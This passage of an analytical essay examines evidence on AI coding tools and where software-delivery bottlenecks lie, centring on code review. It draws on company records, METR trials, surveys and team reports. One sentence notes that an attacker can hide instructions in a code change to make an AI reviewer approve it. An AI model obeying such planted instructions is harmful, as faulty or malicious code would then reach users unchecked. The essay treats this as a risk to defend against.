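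The longer reviews are weaker evidence for this than the comments and revisions. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time each spent in review rose by 58.5%, which would have more than doubled reviewers' work if they had worked continuously through each review. Woodruff estimates that review labour rose by only 43.4%. Much of the added time was probably spent waiting for the pull request's author to answer or for a busy reviewer to return, and a larger number of pull requests would also cause such waits.

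Longer approval times also don't fully explain why pull requests rose 35.7% but resolved issues rose only 13.7%, because a queue that has stopped growing delays changes without reducing their number. Reviewers may be rejecting more changes, or developers may need more pull requests to finish each issue. Woodruff takes the gap as a sign that reviewers are catching bad code, and the lack of any clear change in bug reports per developer fits that. But Woodruff points out that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures and that the paper has no data on outages.

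Companies have responded roughly as Goldratt would advise, by moving effort to the constraint, which is code review. Woodruff reports that coding labour fell by 22.7% as review labour rose. The Microsoft XIT team similarly moved labour to its constraint when it turned a tester into a developer. Hiring helps more slowly because 82.8% of reviews come from people who already know the code, and a newcomer needs time to learn it. Although 79.1% of the companies had adopted AI review tools, humans still did most of the reviewing.

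Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. Output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. It levels off in the first case for the same reason as the 26% limit in the worked example, which is that unlimited code cannot replace a reviewer's effort. The figures depend on assumptions about how fast AI will improve and how companies will use it, so they are more useful for showing how much review speed matters than as forecasts. Woodruff worries that managers will try to reach the higher figure by having changes approved with less care, which a chart of approval times would not distinguish from a real improvement in review speed.

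Testing can also delay code. CircleCI, which sells continuous integration, has published data on 28 million automated runs of its service. According to O'Reilly, the data show heavy activity on the separate copies of the code where developers prepare changes, but flat or falling throughput on the main code. This fits a constraint between writing and merging, though CircleCI profits if customers decide the constraint is testing. The result is less encouraging than Chen and Stratton's, but a team that merges fewer, larger changes would have lower throughput by this measure even if it delivered as much as before.

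### Other explanations for the gains

None of these studies assigned AI tools at random. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take, and have little to do with how fast a company is growing. That is plausible for many companies, but one that rushes the tools through approval may also have a new head of engineering or an urgent product launch, either of which could raise output without AI. Engineers at companies that have not officially adopted AI may use it privately, which would make the measured effect too small.

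The GitHub study's comparison group has a similar problem. The matched developers worked a year earlier, so anything else that made GitHub users more active in the meantime would count as an effect of AI. The study also covers only public projects. Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's internal records and found that it had identified 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, though it captured 73% of those people's use of the agent.

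The companies in Chen and Stratton's study all use engineering analytics, and Woodruff suspects that they are better organised than most. If so, their reviewers may catch faults that would reach users elsewhere, and the number of bug reports may not stay steady at other companies.

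## Controlled trials, surveys and reports from teams

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of company and repository records because they assign AI use at random. The best-known trials with experienced developers come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. They measure how long a developer spends on a task, so they are better evidence about coding speed than about finished software.

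### Trials of single tasks

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, that took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models of the time. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

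The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved so much since. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today, because surveys rely on the same kind of judgement.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In the table, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
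|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time per task | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Its results are a good reason to stop quoting the 19% slowdown as current, but they don't provide a reliable figure to replace it.

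Coding agents also make tasks harder to time, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. If a developer supervises two agents at once and each task still takes two hours, a trial that times tasks may show no gain even though output has doubled.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. The pilot gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from the newer model over the older one, not the total gain from AI.

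None of these trials can show where a team's constraint lies. Becker and colleagues counted the developer's work, including revisions after code review, but not the reviewer's work or the time a change spent waiting. If AI cuts a two-hour task by 18%, the developer saves about 22 minutes, whether the change goes live the same day or waits a week for approval. To find out whether the saved time helps a team deliver more, researchers would have to assign AI to whole teams at random and count what each team delivers.

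### What people report in surveys

DORA, a research programme at Google, runs one of the larger surveys of software teams. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes answers from nearly 5,000 technology workers. In the previous year's data, greater use of AI was associated with lower throughput. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that by 2025 it was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability, meaning releases that cause trouble and need repair. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) concludes that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability.

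If throughput really rose, coding must have been holding some of these teams back. The instability adds to what *The Phoenix Project* calls unplanned work. But the survey shows only correlations, and well-run teams may have adopted AI sooner. DORA's main message is that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. This is plausible, but hard to disprove unless someone classifies teams as strong or weak before they adopt the tools.

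A May 2026 DORA report on the return on AI spending describes a dip in productivity for one to three months before output climbs, according to the podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026). If a study ended after three months, researchers could therefore mistake a slowdown from learning for a lasting effect. The GitHub study avoided this by measuring output after a longer wait.

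Surveys about code review give more direct evidence of a constraint. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers that LeadDev published in November 2026. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said developers were opening at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Some 38% said reviews had become slower, while 25% said they had become faster.

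These answers broadly agree with the company records, which show longer reviews. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and gains if managers worry about review capacity. People can also see where work piles up without knowing whether extra capacity there would raise output. In the shelf workshop, orders pile up in front of both the saw and the drill, and someone who works at the saw might well call it the biggest bottleneck. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar pressure on reviewers in a report from JetBrains, which also makes programming tools.

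InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, the company behind Jira, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Checking and correcting AI output may have used up the time they once saved. Developers may also have come to take AI for granted and forgotten how long the work used to take.

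METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, about a quarter of them software engineers, on how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive chart that would once have taken days, although the project hardly needs it.

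Respondents reported a threefold speed, which is a gain of 200%, and a gain in value of 40% to 100%, so by their own account a fifth to a half of the extra speed turned into extra value. Chen and Stratton's latest figures for pull requests and resolved issues imply a share in the same range. The agreement may be a coincidence, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR suspects exaggeration. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

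### Coding as a share of working time

A common explanation for the modest gains doesn't need the theory of constraints at all. If coding takes 30% of a developer's time, doubling its speed saves only 15%. More generally, if coding takes a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, the time needed for each change falls by s × (1 − 1/k). A developer who is always busy can then finish more changes:

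Output is multiplied by 1 / (1 − s × (1 − 1/k))

| Coding's share of time | Time saved if coding speed doubles | Extra output if coding speed doubles | Extra output if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | 8% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% | 18% | 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 100% |

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the share of time spent coding, which varies between jobs and with the definition of coding. If only typing counts, a developer who spends the morning finding the cause of a bug and five minutes correcting one line has done only five minutes of coding.

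The records from the previous section offer a rough check. In the GitHub study, people with supervised agents opened 65% more pull requests. If coding takes 30% of the time, faster coding cannot fully explain this increase, because even instant coding would add only 43%. To open 65% more pull requests in the same hours, developers would have had to cut the time spent on each by at least 39%. The agents may have helped with other work, such as testing, or the developers may have spent more hours on public projects or split their work into smaller pieces. With a 30% share, the 35.7% rise that Chen and Stratton found would require coding to become about eight times as fast.

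The calculation also assumes that the developer's time is the constraint. If changes are already waiting for a separate team of testers, the 15% saved adds nothing to output. But where the same people write and review code, they can spend the hours they save on reviewing. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) puts review at 10–15% of working hours in large organisations. Suppose a team spends 30 of every 100 hours on coding and 12.5 on review. The changes Woodruff reported, a 22.7% fall in coding labour and a 43.4% rise in review labour, would save the team about 7 hours of coding and add about 5 hours of review.

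Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the amount of code merged to estimate a much larger gain. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa accepts that coding is only part of research, but calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output under every model considered. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. In the GitHub study, people with supervised agents also produced about eight times as many lines but only 20% more releases, which is a reason to doubt Kwa's estimate.

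### Testing, integration and requirements

Reports from individual teams show how teams experience a constraint, but they can't establish how common it is. Jeremy Miller, who develops open-source tools for programmers, describes testing in detail in *AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development* (2026). Miller calls continuous integration the "ultimate" bottleneck for these tools. AI made tests easy to write, so the team wrote many more, and a change to one of its programs now sets off 46 separate checks. The checks run on GitHub's servers, and GitHub limits how many can run at once.

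Much of this constraint is a policy, since the team decides which checks a change must pass. Miller proposes running only the relevant checks and has begun to run some tests on local machines. In Goldratt's terms, this exploits the constraint before anyone pays for more servers. Miller also names personal energy as a bottleneck, because reviewing code and making decisions for several agents is exhausting. Memory limits how many agents Miller's computer can run at once, but that number is already more than Miller can supervise. Faster tests might therefore raise output only a little before Miller's attention became the constraint.

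The best evidence on integration, the work of combining everybody's changes into the main code, again comes from CircleCI. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in the company's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), draws on more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Since the first quarter, builds of the main code had failed less often, teams had repaired them sooner, and automated runs had become faster. Yet most teams were not delivering any faster. Daily activity on developers' separate copies of the code had grown by 40%, which CircleCI takes as a sign of more unfinished work.

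The improvement in testing allows a crude check of the theory. If slow or failing tests had been the constraint in most of these teams, better testing should have raised their output. It didn't, so the constraint was probably elsewhere, perhaps in review or in developers' attention. The result is surprising because it comes from a company that sells testing. However, the comparison covers only a few months, and some of the unfinished work may be experiments that nobody intended to deliver.

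InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes merged into Spotify's main code each month more than doubled, so review does not seem to have blocked all the extra work. Spotify instead had to adapt its testing, monitoring of running software and ability to withdraw faulty releases. Merged changes are only an intermediate measure, and the doubling doesn't show that listeners got twice as many improvements.

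The claim that the constraint moves to requirements rests mostly on argument. Hans Dockter, the founder of a company that sells tools for building and testing software, accepts in Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC* that checking, review and release hold back most teams today. He predicts that deciding what to build will be the bottleneck once those steps keep pace with coding. *The DevOps Handbook* gives the same order. METR's finding that speed rose more than value suggests that some people already struggle to choose useful work.

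Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that companies have become less strict about choosing what to work on. Product managers used to rank requests carefully because developers' time was expensive, but now anyone can turn an idea into code and send it to review. If Gill is right, the ranking limited how much work entered the system, as the rope does in Goldratt's scheduling method. A company that drops the ranking because code is easier to produce will overload its reviewers. It could restore the limit by admitting new work only as fast as reviewers can approve it, much as the Microsoft XIT team did for its developers.

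### Whether AI can take over code review

Monperrus, a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, proposes removing the review bottleneck altogether. *The End of Code Review* argues that people no longer need to read most changes, because coding agents can find defects, enforce style and explain the code to the team more cheaply. If people must approve the code that agents write, the queue grows as the agents improve. Reviewers under pressure then approve whatever looks right and passes the tests, so review delays changes without being a real check.

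The LeadDev survey partly supports this description. Although 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand, 58% said they understand the code's purpose but not every detail. Another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Monperrus also cites older research at Microsoft that found human reviewers rarely catch deep logic errors.

Monperrus argues from existing studies and reports no new experiment. Part of the evidence is that agents solve more than 80% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in open-source programs. That is a different skill from reviewing code, because the agent is told what is wrong, whereas a reviewer has to notice a problem nobody has mentioned. Monperrus also cites more relevant studies, in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained people.

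*At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* compares 18 Jellyfish engineers during the 43 working days before and after they started using Cursor's Bugbot, an AI code reviewer, in June 2025. Pull requests per engineer rose from 11.4 to 23.9, and reported bugs per engineer fell from 2.7 to 2.2. There was no comparison group in that period, and human reviewers still approved the changes.

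The doubling mostly reflects smaller pull requests. Jellyfish says their average size fell from 1,481 lines to 268, so the total code submitted per engineer fell by about 62%. It gives the same two sizes for an early 2026 comparison between the 18 users and 54 colleagues without Bugbot, so one pair may be a mistake, but the total is about 62% lower either way. Smaller changes can be better because they are easier to check. Jellyfish also reports that the share of pull requests for which reviewers asked for revisions fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. Because there were twice as many pull requests, the number needing revision rose slightly, from about 10 to 13.

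By early 2026, Bugbot users opened about twice as many pull requests as their colleagues, but their median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5. Jellyfish attributes the delay to competition for human reviewers. By Little's law, Bugbot users would have nearly seven times as many pull requests in progress, although this is a rough estimate because the law uses averages rather than medians. AI review gave developers quick comments, but human review remained the constraint. Chen and Stratton likewise found that people still do most reviews at companies with AI review tools.

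Removing human review would shorten the queue, but an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose two reviewers each overlook 20 faults in every 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 faults get past both, but if they overlook the same faults, all 20 do. Monperrus accepts this risk and recommends several independent agents based on different models. Many companies have not taken that precaution, as 47% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. An attacker can also hide instructions in a change to make an AI reviewer approve it, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence.

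Another objection is that people who stop reading code will stop understanding it. A team could then find, when an urgent fault appears, that it depends on its agents as much as Parts Unlimited depended on Brent. Monperrus answers that agents can explain each change on request, but concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with mentoring and pair programming. Both would use up some of the hours developers had saved.

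Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that open-source projects had moved towards human review, at least until early 2026. In mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. The share then fell to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. Some of this review may not count as independent, because in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's work was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as the author, independent review is less common for agents' work than for people's; otherwise it is more common.

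Accountability for a change is harder to hand over to AI than the work of checking it. LeadDev asked who is responsible when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

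CodeRabbit already works roughly this way. According to Gill, most of its low-risk changes go out without human review, and engineers who release risky changes without requesting review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves. This keeps trivial work away from the constraint, as Bill's department did for Brent, but it depends on recognising risky changes in advance. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said their reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.
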